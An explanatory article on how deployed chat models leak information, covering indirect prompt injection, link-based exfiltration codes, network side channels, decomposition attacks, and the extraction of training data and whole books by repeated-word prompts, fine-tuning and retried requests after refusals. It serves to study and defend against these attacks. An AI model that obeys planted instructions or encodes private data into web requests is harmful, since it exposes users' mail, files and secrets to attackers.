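# Information leakage from deployed instruction-tuned language models, and layered defences against it

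## What a deployed chat model holds, and who can observe it

Information leakage occurs when a system reveals information to people who have no right to it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can leak information in more ways than most software. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Products built on these models answer questions, search the web, read a customer's email and files and, increasingly, act on what they find there. Such a product may reveal a passage from the model's training text, a company's hidden instructions, the contents of an email, or just the subject of a private conversation. Not all of these leaks are visible in the reply on the screen.

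### How a model becomes a product

After its first training, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a typical sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. People write good answers for the model to imitate; others compare answers and mark the better one; a separate model learns to predict those preferences; and developers then adjust the chat model until its answers score well. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and declines some of them. The extra training changes what the model tends to write but does not reliably remove what the first training stored, which is how researchers in 2023 could get ChatGPT to reproduce long stretches of its training text.

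The operator, the business that builds a product on the model, is often a different company from the model's developer. It writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's messages and that the user usually cannot see. NIST's example is two short sentences that give the model the role of a financial assistant and instruct it to be concise. Real system prompts can run to pages, and operators may regard them as trade secrets.

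The context is all the text the model reads for one reply. It begins with the system prompt, followed by the conversation so far. Many products also use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for anything relevant to the question and adds what it finds to the context. For example, a financial assistant might be given a company's quarterly results when someone asks about them. Memory works in much the same way. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks, explains that commercial chatbots store details such as a user's location or occupation as text and keep them for later sessions. The model can also use tools. When its output takes an agreed form, software outside the model runs a search, opens a web page or sends a message, then adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A product that repeats this loop until it has finished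 a task is an agent.

Chat services commonly stream their replies, sending each piece as soon as the model has produced it. Encryption hides the text of the pieces but does not by itself hide their size or timing. Many customers also share the same servers. To save work, a provider may keep a prompt cache, which stores intermediate results for the opening of a request and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. The later request then gets its first word sooner. Some providers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text. Du and colleagues describe how both methods turn differences in private text into differences in time that an outsider can measure.

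### Where the secrets lie, and who can look

A deployed chat product can hold secrets in the model's weights, in its context or in the infrastructure that customers share. The weights, billions of numbers set during training, hold any passages the model has memorised, and a competitor may want the weights themselves. The context holds the system prompt, retrieved files, memories, mail and everything the user has typed. The operator cannot simply leave this text out, because the model needs it to do its job. The shared infrastructure holds traces of other people's requests in cached prompt prefixes and in the running records of any filter that pools queries from many customers to detect attacks.

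Four kinds of observer matter most. The user sees the reply. The author of a document that the model reads, who may be a stranger to the user, sees nothing directly but can influence what the model does. An eavesdropper on the network sees encrypted traffic. Another customer of the same service sees how the service treats that customer's own requests. NIST classifies attackers by whether they control training data, queries, outside resources such as web pages, or the model itself. Users and fellow customers can send queries, and the document's author controls a resource. An eavesdropper can learn something without controlling any of these, so reviewing only prompts and replies will miss this observer.

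The document's author can use indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or web page, so that the model follows them. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named and first mapped out this method in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They demonstrated it against Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, and against their own test applications. In the chat sidebar of Microsoft's browser, the instructions worked even when they were invisible to human visitors to the page. The attack is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for each. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs.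 A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the system to approve it, and the model treats the line as part of its instructions.

Information can reach these observers by several routes. One is the text the model writes, which for many models includes intermediate reasoning as well as the final answer. Du and colleagues warn that a model helping with medical appointments could put a patient's condition in that reasoning, from which it may later leak. Another route is the assistant's actions. Whenever it opens a link, whoever runs the site receives the requested address, which can contain private text. A programming interface, through which a customer's own software calls the model, may also return numbers such as the probability of each token, and NIST lists withholding them among the measures that weaken some attacks. Size and timing can also reveal information, and an observer can measure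 them without reading any of the text.

| Where the secret lies | What it is | Who can learn it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Passages memorised from the training text | User | Words of the reply |
| Weights | Facts about the model's internal design | User of the programming interface | Extra numbers returned with the reply |
| Context | System prompt; retrieved files in full | User | Words of the reply |
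| Context | Mail, files, stored memories | Author of a document the model reads | Actions: a web request or an outgoing message |
| Context | Subject of the conversation; lengths of the tokens | Eavesdropper on the network | Size and timing of encrypted messages |
| Shared machinery | Opening of someone else's request | Another customer | Timing: a faster first word |
| Shared machinery | Whether someone else has sent a certain query | Another customer | The service's acceptance or refusal of a test query |

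What an observer can obtain differs a good deal from row to row. Exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it, can expose whole messages when an injected instruction succeeds. Timing more often supports only a guess, which an observer may be able to improve by repeating the measurement.

### What counts as a side channel

In the strict sense, a side channel is an observable by-product of a system's operation, such as timing, message size or the fact that a web request was made, that unintentionally reveals information. The term comes from cryptography. NIST's glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* applies it to physical cryptosystems and lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. NIST's broader entry, *side channel*, covers programs in general, where an attacker infers a secret from "non-functional characteristics" such as execution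 time or memory, or from indirect effects of the hardware. The eavesdropper's row in the table and *Whisper Leak* (2025), a side-channel attack on language models, both fall under this strict sense. The researchers behind *Whisper Leak* worked with OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and other vendors on the response.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, deliberately broaden the term "side channel" to cover any case in which an attacker learns significantly more about the training data or users' queries by probing the components around a model than from the model alone. Their best example is a safeguard called an output filter, a check outside the model that inspects a reply before delivery. Some of these filters block any reply that copies training text word for word, so each block confirms that the text was in the training set. They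 used that signal to work out the cut-off date of the training data behind GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and in a separate test on a public model they recovered private cryptographic keys from its training set. They did this by sending queries and looking at the answers, without measuring any hardware.

Many security writers use "side channel" more loosely, for any unintended way for information to get out. *Silent Egress* (2026) discusses side-channel leakage and data exfiltration under one heading, though its own subject is sensitive data that leaves through an agent's tool calls. By the strict definition, an assistant that requests a web address with a password written into it is not using a side channel, because the site receives the password as content. The fact that the assistant opened a page at a particular time is a by-product. The two kinds of leak need different remedies.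 Restricting which sites the assistant may contact would stop the password but leave message sizes visible, while padding every message to the same length would hide the sizes but let the password through. *Silent Egress* judged leaks by observed network traffic because inspecting the model's text could not detect the attacks it studied, and this point about measurement applies to both kinds of leak.

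### One request to an office assistant

An office manager uses an assistant that can read her mail and open web pages. She asks it to summarise the morning's messages from suppliers and check one supplier's current prices online. The context now holds the operator's system prompt, a few remembered facts about her, and a dozen emails, including one from a sender she does not know. It will soon also hold the text of a web page. Several parties could learn something from this request.

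- The manager reads the summary. Its words might also show her parts of the system prompt, or of a file that the retrieval software can reach and she should not.
- The operator and the model's provider receive the context in the ordinary course of running the product. Her employer has agreed to that, so it is no leak, but any logs they keep are further copies that could get out.
- The unknown sender can plant an instruction in the email. If the model follows it, the assistant requests a page on the sender's own site with a line from another supplier's message built into the address, and the sender finds that line in the site's visitor log. The summary may look perfectly normal.
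- The supplier whose prices she wanted learns, with no attack by anyone, that a visitor looked at a certain page at a certain time.
- The maker of any other tool connected to the assistant may get more than the tool needs. Du and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a malicious weather service used a legitimate banking tool to discover account balances.
- Someone on the office network sees the size and timing of the encrypted messages and may infer the subject.
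- Another customer of the provider, if customers share a prompt cache, can send a request with a guessed opening and time the first word. A match has to run from the very first token, so here the guesser would need the operator's system prompt right before reaching anything of hers.

If she then asks for a draft reply, its recipient also becomes an observer. Du and colleagues give the example of an assistant that drafts an email to an employee's manager and mentions that the employee is talking to other companies about a job. The model used a fact from its context in the wrong place, without any attack.

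Some of these parties may be the same person. Whoever sent the email could also be watching the network, and *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) stresses that an attacker can combine evidence from several noisy channels even when each reveals only a little.

### Exploits, vulnerabilities and layers of defence

Suppose the operator hears about the unknown sender's email and blocks its exact wording. The researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data in 2023 used a database example to explain why that kind of repair falls short. If a website builds its database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor can enter a piece of SQL, the usual command language of databases, instead of a name and make the database delete a table. The careless pasting is the vulnerability, the flaw that makes the harm possible, and the visitor's entry is an exploit, one way of using that flaw.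 A firewall that rejects every entry containing the words for deleting a table will stop this visitor, but there are other ways to delete the table. Similarly, they argued, a filter against their prompt would stop the exploit, but ChatGPT would still have its training text memorised.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs that text. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because a language model predicts the next token from everything before it and does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. He is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword without limit. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and not using language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

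The standard way to act on advice of this kind is defence in depth, which means arranging several different safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause the harm. The term comes from the military, where an army gives up ground slowly instead of holding a single line, so that the attack loses force as it advances. Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, credits the US National Security Agency (NSA) with first applying the strategy to network security. The NSA describes an adversary who breaks through one barrier and promptly meets another, until the attack ends. Nuclear engineers use a more demanding version. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes consecutive and independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before people or the environment were harmed.

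For secrets the nuclear version is probably the better guide. A leaked secret can't be taken back the way an army retakes lost ground, so slowing an attacker down helps only if somebody notices in time. Adding layers also doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. NIST cautions that detectors built from language models may have failures that correlate with those of the models they monitor. In the office example, a second model that checks the summary for private data wouldn't stop the unknown sender, because the stolen line left in a web address. David C passes on a simpler rule, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Ordinary software could enforce this by cutting off web access whenever a stranger's email is in the context. The manager would then have to request her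 supplier's prices separately.

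## What theory says about closing one leak at a time

If ordinary software cuts off the office assistant's web access whenever a stranger's email is in the context, the stranger can no longer collect stolen text from a website's visitor log. The rule doesn't change the sizes of the encrypted messages or the words of the summary, so both can still leak information. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, can measure how much leakage the rule removes and how much remains.

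### Leakage as a sum over routes

Let S be the secret and O what an observer sees. The entropy H(S) measures, in bits, how uncertain the observer is about the secret beforehand. A secret with sixteen equally likely values has an entropy of four bits, because four well-chosen yes-or-no questions would settle it. The leakage is the mutual information between S and O, which is the average drop in that uncertainty once the observer has seen O:

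I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S | O)

It is zero when O is statistically independent of S, and it equals H(S) when O always gives the secret away. For an observer with several routes, O₁ to Oₘ, the chain rule splits the total into a sum:

I(S; O₁, …, Oₘ) = I(S; O₁) + I(S; O₂ | O₁) + … + I(S; Oₘ | O₁, …, Oₘ₋₁)

Each term measures only the information a route leaks beyond what the earlier routes leak. The order is arbitrary, so the operator can make the last route the one it plans to close. Closing that route removes the last term and leaves the others unchanged.

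Suppose the secret is which of sixteen suppliers the manager is about to drop. The suppliers come from four countries and sell four products, with one supplier for each combination. If a web request reveals the country and the size of the traffic reveals the product, each route leaks two bits, and someone who sees both can identify the supplier. Blocking the web request leaves two bits, enough to narrow the sixteen suppliers to four. If the traffic size instead reveals the country, blocking the web request gains nothing, because the observer still learns the country from the traffic. But when one route carries an encrypted message and another carries the key, closing either one removes the whole leak. The value of closing a route therefore depends on what else the observer can see, and can't be measured from that route alone.

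Much of the research on language models has measured only the term for leakage through the reply. As *Silent Egress* points out, earlier privacy work mostly treated the model as a passive text generator and looked for leaks in the text it produced. A perfect check on the reply would reduce that term to zero but leave the term for tool requests unchanged.

The sum is a limited guide to risk. It describes the routes as they are now, but an adaptive attacker, who changes method in response to a defence, may extract more through the routes that remain. It is also an average. A system that reveals an entire 40-bit password once in a hundred sessions leaks 0.4 bits per session, the same as one that reveals a hundredth of the password every time, but only the first ever exposes the whole password in a single session. The sum also does not measure harm, since even a single bit, such as whether a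 company is for sale, can be damaging to leak.

The chain rule also covers one route that an attacker uses many times. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat each query to a model as a new observation. If no query can leak more than I bits, whatever the attacker already knows, then N queries leak at most N × I. For an attacker who wants to pick out a hidden text from K equally likely candidates, with a chance of error no greater than ε, they derive a minimum:

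N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

Recovering a 40-bit secret with a 1% chance of error therefore takes at least 39 queries if each leaks one bit, or 386 if each leaks a tenth of a bit. The paper's better-known formula, log(1/ε)/I, follows from this one when K is large, but the paper also states it for a yes-or-no target, where it fails. One query that reveals the yes-or-no answer leaks one bit and is enough, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven queries at 1% error.

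The experiments hold up better than that part of the theory. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models to recover system prompts, get past refusals and retrieve text that the models had supposedly unlearned. Attackers who revised each query based on the last reply needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the model's numerical scores for each token, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. Attackers who paraphrased a fixed list needed far more queries, and the extra information helped them little.

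### Zero leakage

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, a formal standard for systems that must leak nothing. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) summarises it as the requirement that actions in one security domain do not affect what another domain observes. The office assistant satisfies noninterference towards the stranger if everything the stranger can observe would be the same whatever the other emails in the inbox contained. The mutual information between those emails and the stranger's view is then zero.

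Few useful systems meet the standard in full. Even a login page falls short, because its response to a guess depends on the password. Designers therefore have to specify which information flows they allow and which observations they assume an attacker can make. For example, a proof that ignores timing gives no protection against an attacker who measures response times.

Noninterference also shows that the theft in the office example needs two flows, so cutting either one prevents it. The stranger's text has to influence what the assistant does, and then the manager's mail has to influence what the stranger sees. Information-flow control systems try to cut such flows in ordinary software by labelling data and blocking actions that would send it where its label forbids. Labelling is not enough without blocking, a point Pant and colleagues take from Andrei Sabelfeld and Andrew Myers's 2003 work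 on programming languages.

### A choice among harmless pages

An assistant can break noninterference without putting private text into a request. Suppose it may open any of k fixed pages on a site, and the site's owner can see which one it opens. Each request can then carry up to log₂ k bits. *ZombieAgent*, an attack on ChatGPT by the security company Radware, used 37 pages, one for each letter and digit and one for the space. With 37 pages, each request can carry up to 5.2 bits, and eight requests can carry about 42, enough to identify one possibility among 3.5 trillion.

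This matters for a sensible rule described in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). An agent may load an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or the user sees a warning. The rule stops the leak OpenAI set out to prevent, in which an attacker has the assistant compose a new address with a password in it. But it places no limit on k. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, says that anyone with a larger website probably already has 36 indexed pages and could create thousands. With 4,096 pages, each request could carry 12 bits. According to the post, OpenAI's own technical paper acknowledges the problem.

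Embrace The Red proposes that an agent should never visit the same address twice in a session. This would break the simplest code, in which each page stands for a character, because ordinary words repeat letters. But it would have little effect on the route's capacity. Eight different pages out of 37, opened in a chosen order, can still carry 40.5 bits, or about 25 if the requests arrive in scrambled order. Limiting the number of pages and requests lowers the capacity, but also makes the assistant worse at browsing.

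An agent can also leak information without following a planted code. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studies pages that offer an agent several links, each suited to a different task. By picking the link it needs, the agent reveals to the site's owner which of four tasks it is working on, which is two bits of information. The owner can learn the same thing from how many times the agent asks for the next item in a catalogue, the order in which it fetches three files, or how much of a large file it downloads. In one version, the owner watches whether the agent sends a request at all, so the absence of a request is also informative.

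The assistant would leak nothing by this route if it chose which pages to open before reading the mail, and then opened exactly those pages whatever the mail contained, because the choice could not depend on the mail. The manager, however, could no longer have it look up something that a message mentions.

### Inference from permitted answers

A user can learn a forbidden fact from answers that even a perfect output filter would allow. An assistant might refuse to name the employees who will lose their jobs on Friday, yet answer questions about which laptops the company will collect that day and whose calendars are empty the week after.

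*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls someone who works in this way an inferential adversary, as distinct from a security adversary, who tries to make the model produce a forbidden output. In its tests, a small model broke a forbidden multiple-choice question about dangerous biology or chemistry into six innocent-looking ones, put them to the much larger Llama 3.1 70B behind safety filters, and combined the answers. The score measured how far the small model's confidence in the correct option rose, with more weight given to cases where it ended up nearly sure. With Mistral 7B as the small model, the method scored 0.95 on the biology questions, against 0.43 for an established jailbreak, and the filters flagged it 0.34 times per attack, against 1.15 for the jailbreak. The question sets were small (35 in biology, 64 in chemistry), and with Mistral the advantage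 in chemistry was not statistically significant.

Their theory puts a bound on what the permitted answers can add up to. If each answer, taken alone, leaks no more than ε about the forbidden fact, then k answers leak no more than

kε + dependence terms

The dependence terms measure how much the answers still depend on one another once the fact is fixed. They are zero if the answers are then independent. Even then, the bound grows with every question, so an operator who wants to cap total leakage must divide that cap among all the questions an attacker may ask.

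Glukhov and colleagues give a mechanism that keeps to such a budget. It returns the model's answer with probability t and a blank otherwise, where t is ε divided by the largest leak that any single answer could cause. Suppose the operator will tolerate a total leak of one bit over 100 questions with independent answers, and the worst answer would leak half a bit. Then ε is 0.01, t is 0.02, and an honest user gets a blank 98 times out of 100. Their definition of usefulness gives a blank no value, so usefulness also falls to 2%.

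They also prove a limit for every mechanism of this kind. An honest user can learn a lot only if what they want to know is largely separate from the forbidden fact, or if the answers lead an attacker towards permitted conclusions. A recipe assistant could protect a payroll file and stay almost as useful, but an assistant that helps a personnel department plan around the layoffs could not, because the useful answers and the revealing ones are mostly the same. In practice, no operator can compute the worst-case leak over every possible attacker's prior beliefs, so the result is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for designing a product.

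### Can a model keep instructions and data apart?

The theft in the office began when the model followed instructions in a stranger's email. If training could reliably stop models from following planted instructions, that flow would disappear and many of the others would matter less. Pant and colleagues argue that no training can guarantee this.

Pant and colleagues start from how a model processes text. It first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, using the same table for every token, so "send" gets the same numbers in the operator's system prompt and in a stranger's email. Later layers mix information from all positions. They then define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control, which requires the model to make the same control decisions, such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory, for any two untrusted texts that mean the same thing. Odd spelling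 or a meaningless string at the end must make no difference.

The proof rests on three premises:

- Untrusted text enters the computation that produces the control decisions.
- The model can judge where a text came from only by its internal representations, and it cannot do so without error.
- A request has a practically endless number of equivalent wordings, and training, the only thing that teaches the model to treat them alike, covers a finite number of them.

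Any defence inside such a model must therefore be learned. The training set can't include every wording, and nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat an unseen wording like the ones it has seen. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee the property.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that an attack can be worded in endless ways. It would also apply to a model that kept instructions and data in separate representations but still had to learn how to act on the data. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, put the number of 50-token strings over a vocabulary of 100,000 at about 10²⁵⁰, so no test can try them all. They also find that attacks draw on a fairly small number of recurring techniques. A model that learned to resist a technique might therefore resist wordings it had never seen,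 but how often it would do so can't be inferred from the number of possible strings.

The premise about origin is weaker, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. A token's first embedding does not depend on who wrote it, but the model's later states also reflect position and surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume that trusted and untrusted text overlap in these later states. In support, they measured the distance between the two in Llama 3.1 8B and found that it was largest in the early-middle layers and shrank towards the output. A distance cannot establish overlap, because two sets of points can be close together without sharing any. They also concede that even if a model could determine every token's origin from its position, untrusted text could still influence its decisions.

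The last step of the proof doesn't follow from the earlier ones. A lemma shows that good behaviour on a finite sample does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, but the main proof concludes that the property *fails* on an untested wording. A model that made the same control decision whatever it read would satisfy the property perfectly, even with instructions and data in one representation. Such a model would be nearly useless, but its possibility shows that sharing a representation doesn't by itself make the property impossible.

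A model can also have this property and be unsafe, or lack it without causing harm. A model that obeyed every instruction in a stranger's email, however it was phrased, would pass because it treated equivalent texts alike. A cautious model that declined a harmless request because of its strange encoding would fail, though no one would be harmed. In a small test by Pant and colleagues, two models refused all five injection techniques, and only the length and framing of their replies changed. The researchers say this was not a violation in the strict sense.

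A narrower claim still holds. Passing any finite set of test prompts cannot prove that a model will never obey a planted instruction. This is a serious limit for an operator whose only evidence of safety is a test score.

David C reached similar practical advice by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. Parameterised queries enforce a boundary that a database already has, whereas training a model to favour the operator's text tries to add a boundary to a process that has none. He therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. Programmers can fix the classical kind, but he doubts they can fix this one, and he tells designers to assume that an injection could be as harmful as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. His doubt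 is an engineer's judgement about current models, stated as a likelihood.

He also argues against waiting for a cure. He fears that if developers build language models into most applications before thinking about injection, a wave of breaches will follow, similar to the one SQL injection caused. Security researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare.

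### Controls outside the model

Pant and colleagues exclude several designs from their theorem. One is an external policy engine, a separate program that decides whether a tool may run. Others process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or structurally prevent text in untrusted positions from feeding into control decisions. The rule that cuts off web access when a stranger's email is present works as a policy engine, so access stays blocked no matter how much the email confuses the model.

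A system outside the theorem's scope can still be unsafe. If the engine allows 37 pages, a misled model still chooses among them. It can also write the manager a false summary without calling any tool. Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest guarantees of this kind cover only the flow of control and data and do not prevent the model from being misled.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes a slightly broader impossibility argument, based on claims that an agent cannot check. For example, an email might quote the manager as having approved the release of a price list. Sending the list is right if the quotation is genuine, but a leak if it is forged. A fixed policy given identical evidence in both cases must either permit the leak or block the legitimate request. This applies to ordinary software as well as to models. The paper acknowledges that it does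 not show such a pair of cases will always exist, since that depends on the means of verification. In this example, a record of approvals that the email's sender cannot write to would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows that a wrapper, which rewrites a prompt before the model reads it, cannot make every output safe if it also leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. Prompts on the border between safe and unsafe have safe prompts arbitrarily close to them, so such a wrapper must leave some border prompt unchanged too. Under further conditions, a region beyond the border also stays unsafe. Because real text is discrete, the paper applies the argument to a continuous surface drawn through the data, so the border point need not be a prompt that anyone could type. The result does not apply to a gate that blocks requests,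 because a gate can block one prompt and pass a very similar one, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

### Layers and repeated tries

If no single control is complete, an operator will want several. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, all three miss the same attack with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if 5% of attacks defeat all three for a common reason, perhaps because every layer inspects the reply while the data leaves in a web request, the joint miss rate is about 5%, fifty times higher. A fourth layer that reads the same reply would not reduce that 5%, but a control on outgoing requests might remove most of it.

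Testing each layer separately doesn't show how many attacks get past all of them. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks can have a joint miss rate anywhere from zero, if no attack gets past all three, to 10%, if the same attacks get past every layer. To measure the joint rate, the operator has to run the attacks against the whole stack and count the ones that get through.

Attackers can also try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

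| Tries | Joint miss rate of 0.1% | Joint miss rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

In practice, tries are seldom independent. If the layers share a blind spot, an attacker who finds it can succeed on every later try, while one who only repeats a failed method may never succeed. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, attackers who learned from each reply needed far fewer queries than those who did not, so the estimated 63% chance of success after a thousand tries could be much too low for such attackers.

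Repeated attempts do give the operator more chances to notice an attack. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their methods, and he recommends logging enough to spot their failed tool calls. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited tries, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 9%. An attacker who can open a new account after each lockout gets another 9% chance each time.

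## Experiments that extract training data and hidden instructions

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that they spent about $200 on queries to get ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training text, including contact details of real people. The tests researchers normally used had found almost no memorised text in ChatGPT.

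### How chat training hid the memorised text

Researchers usually test a model for memorisation by giving it a scrap of web text and checking whether it continues with a passage copied from its training data. The team ran this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, using random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had produced 50 million tokens. Only 0.02% of those tokens belonged to a copied passage. The figure was 0.85%, about forty times as high, for a sibling model trained to follow instructions but not to converse.

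The difference likely has two causes. A chat service wraps each message in a conversation format, so the model starts a reply instead of continuing the user's text. Developers also train chat models to decline some requests, including requests for training data. The model can still contain memorized training data after both changes.

The team then found that they could stop the model from responding conversationally by asking it to repeat one word indefinitely. It repeated the word several hundred times and then switched to unrelated text, a change the researchers call divergence. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. The model produced memorised text about 150 times as often as it had under the ordinary test. In the strongest setting, over 5% of its output consisted of verbatim copies at least 50 tokens long.

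The researchers can only guess why repetition had this effect. During a model's initial training, developers join many documents into one long sequence, separated by a special marker, and the model learns to start afresh after each marker. Repeating a word may imitate this marker. In LLaMA 7B, a model whose weights anyone can download, the internal state for a much-repeated word moved close to the state for the marker that opens a document. But LLaMA 7B did not then output training text, so this can't be the whole explanation for ChatGPT.

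A second test shows more directly that chat training had hidden the text. The team took 1,000 of the longest passages that ChatGPT had already revealed, showed it the beginning of each, and asked for the rest. It got the next 50 tokens exactly right in 3.5% of cases and nearly right in another 4%, so an ordinary test missed more than nine in ten passages that the researchers knew the model contained. The sibling model completed the same passages far more readily, which suggests both models had retained them from their initial training. An outside auditor with access only to the chat version would probably have declared it safe. The team therefore recommends testing the underlying model as well as the finished product.

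### Matching the output against the web

A model can also write plausible text that never appeared in its training data, so the researchers needed to check its output against that data. OpenAI has not published the data, so as a substitute they combined four public training sets into a searchable collection of nine terabytes, by the paper's count. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words, appeared there word for word. They chose that threshold after looking for overlaps between the collection and news articles written after it. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that figure.

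This makes false positives very unlikely, but the method misses a lot. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of ChatGPT's outputs and found 150 of them, whereas their collection contained only 70. The method also can't recognise private or licensed text that was never on the public web, and leaking such text could do the most harm.

The team examined 15,000 outputs and found that 16.9% contained personal details that also appeared in the collection. The extended version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), used a narrower automated search for phone numbers and email addresses and found them in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs.

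None of these percentages is the share of the training data that ChatGPT can leak. They are shares of what the model wrote, and calculating the other share would require the full training set and every possible request. The researchers could only estimate how much they had left behind. One classical method, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, starts from how often each item has turned up. In its simplest form, the probability that the next item will be new is about

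n₁ / N

where N is the number of items drawn so far, counting repeats, and n₁ is the number of items seen exactly once. ChatGPT had produced over 93% of the memorised passages just once, so the next one would probably have been new too. The extended version, with its final count of 27,171 passages for the same $200, gives no sign that the supply was running out.

The method works less well for predicting the total. When the team tried it on GPT-Neo 6B, a model with public training data, the estimate settled only after hundreds of millions of passages. For ChatGPT, whose size and training data were both secret, they made an informed guess that an attacker with more money could extract about a gigabyte, assuming its output behaved like GPT-Neo's.

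### A patch, and another way in

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the problem on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. They report that the repeated-word attack has since been patched, but that models can still diverge. The patch blocked the request but left the memorised passages in the weights.

The exploit was also a poor test for other models. All twelve open models that the researchers tried diverged, but the ones they describe in detail almost never went on to produce memorised text (less than 0.14% of cases for LLaMA 65B). Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and only 0.35% of the tokens that followed came from known web text. The ordinary test had already shown that the open models had memorised plenty of text, but this exploit rarely extracted it.

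The second attack in the extended version uses fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a copy of a provider's model further on their own examples. Nasr and colleagues used it to weaken the conversational behaviour that had kept the model from reproducing memorised text. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's output tokens that belonged to copied passages rose from 0.08% to 16.9% in the same test. The researchers checked that these passages were not in the examples they had supplied. The attack also worked on GPT-4, which had resisted the repeated-word request, and raised its share from 0.6% to 11.4%.

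Fine-tuning also let the attackers choose which documents to test, which they could not do with divergence. They supplied the beginning of a document and checked whether the model reproduced the rest. For passages that they knew it had memorised, the model produced the next 50 tokens correctly more than 75% of the time. For excerpts from published books, the figure was about 4%, though some of those books may never have been in the training data.

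A filter for repeated words does not stop this attack. The researchers expected a fix to require substantial changes to the fine-tuning service. An operator can avoid the attack by not letting customers fine-tune its model, but some customers want that customisation.

### Whole books from newer models

By 2025, providers had added more safeguards, including filters against reproducing copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book.

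Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, from one run with each model:

| Model | Versions of the request needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation |
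|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 1 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

For comparison, the longest string from ChatGPT in 2023 was a little over 4,000 characters, well under a thousand words.

Testing whether a model has copied a whole book requires a different method from testing a 50-token snippet, because the model may drop a word or change a comma and still be copying. Ahmed and colleagues first found the stretches that matched exactly, then joined neighbours separated by only a few words, and discarded any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is m/|B|, where m is the number of matching words left and |B| is the length of the book. Text the model produces in the wrong order may not count, so the score tends to be too low.

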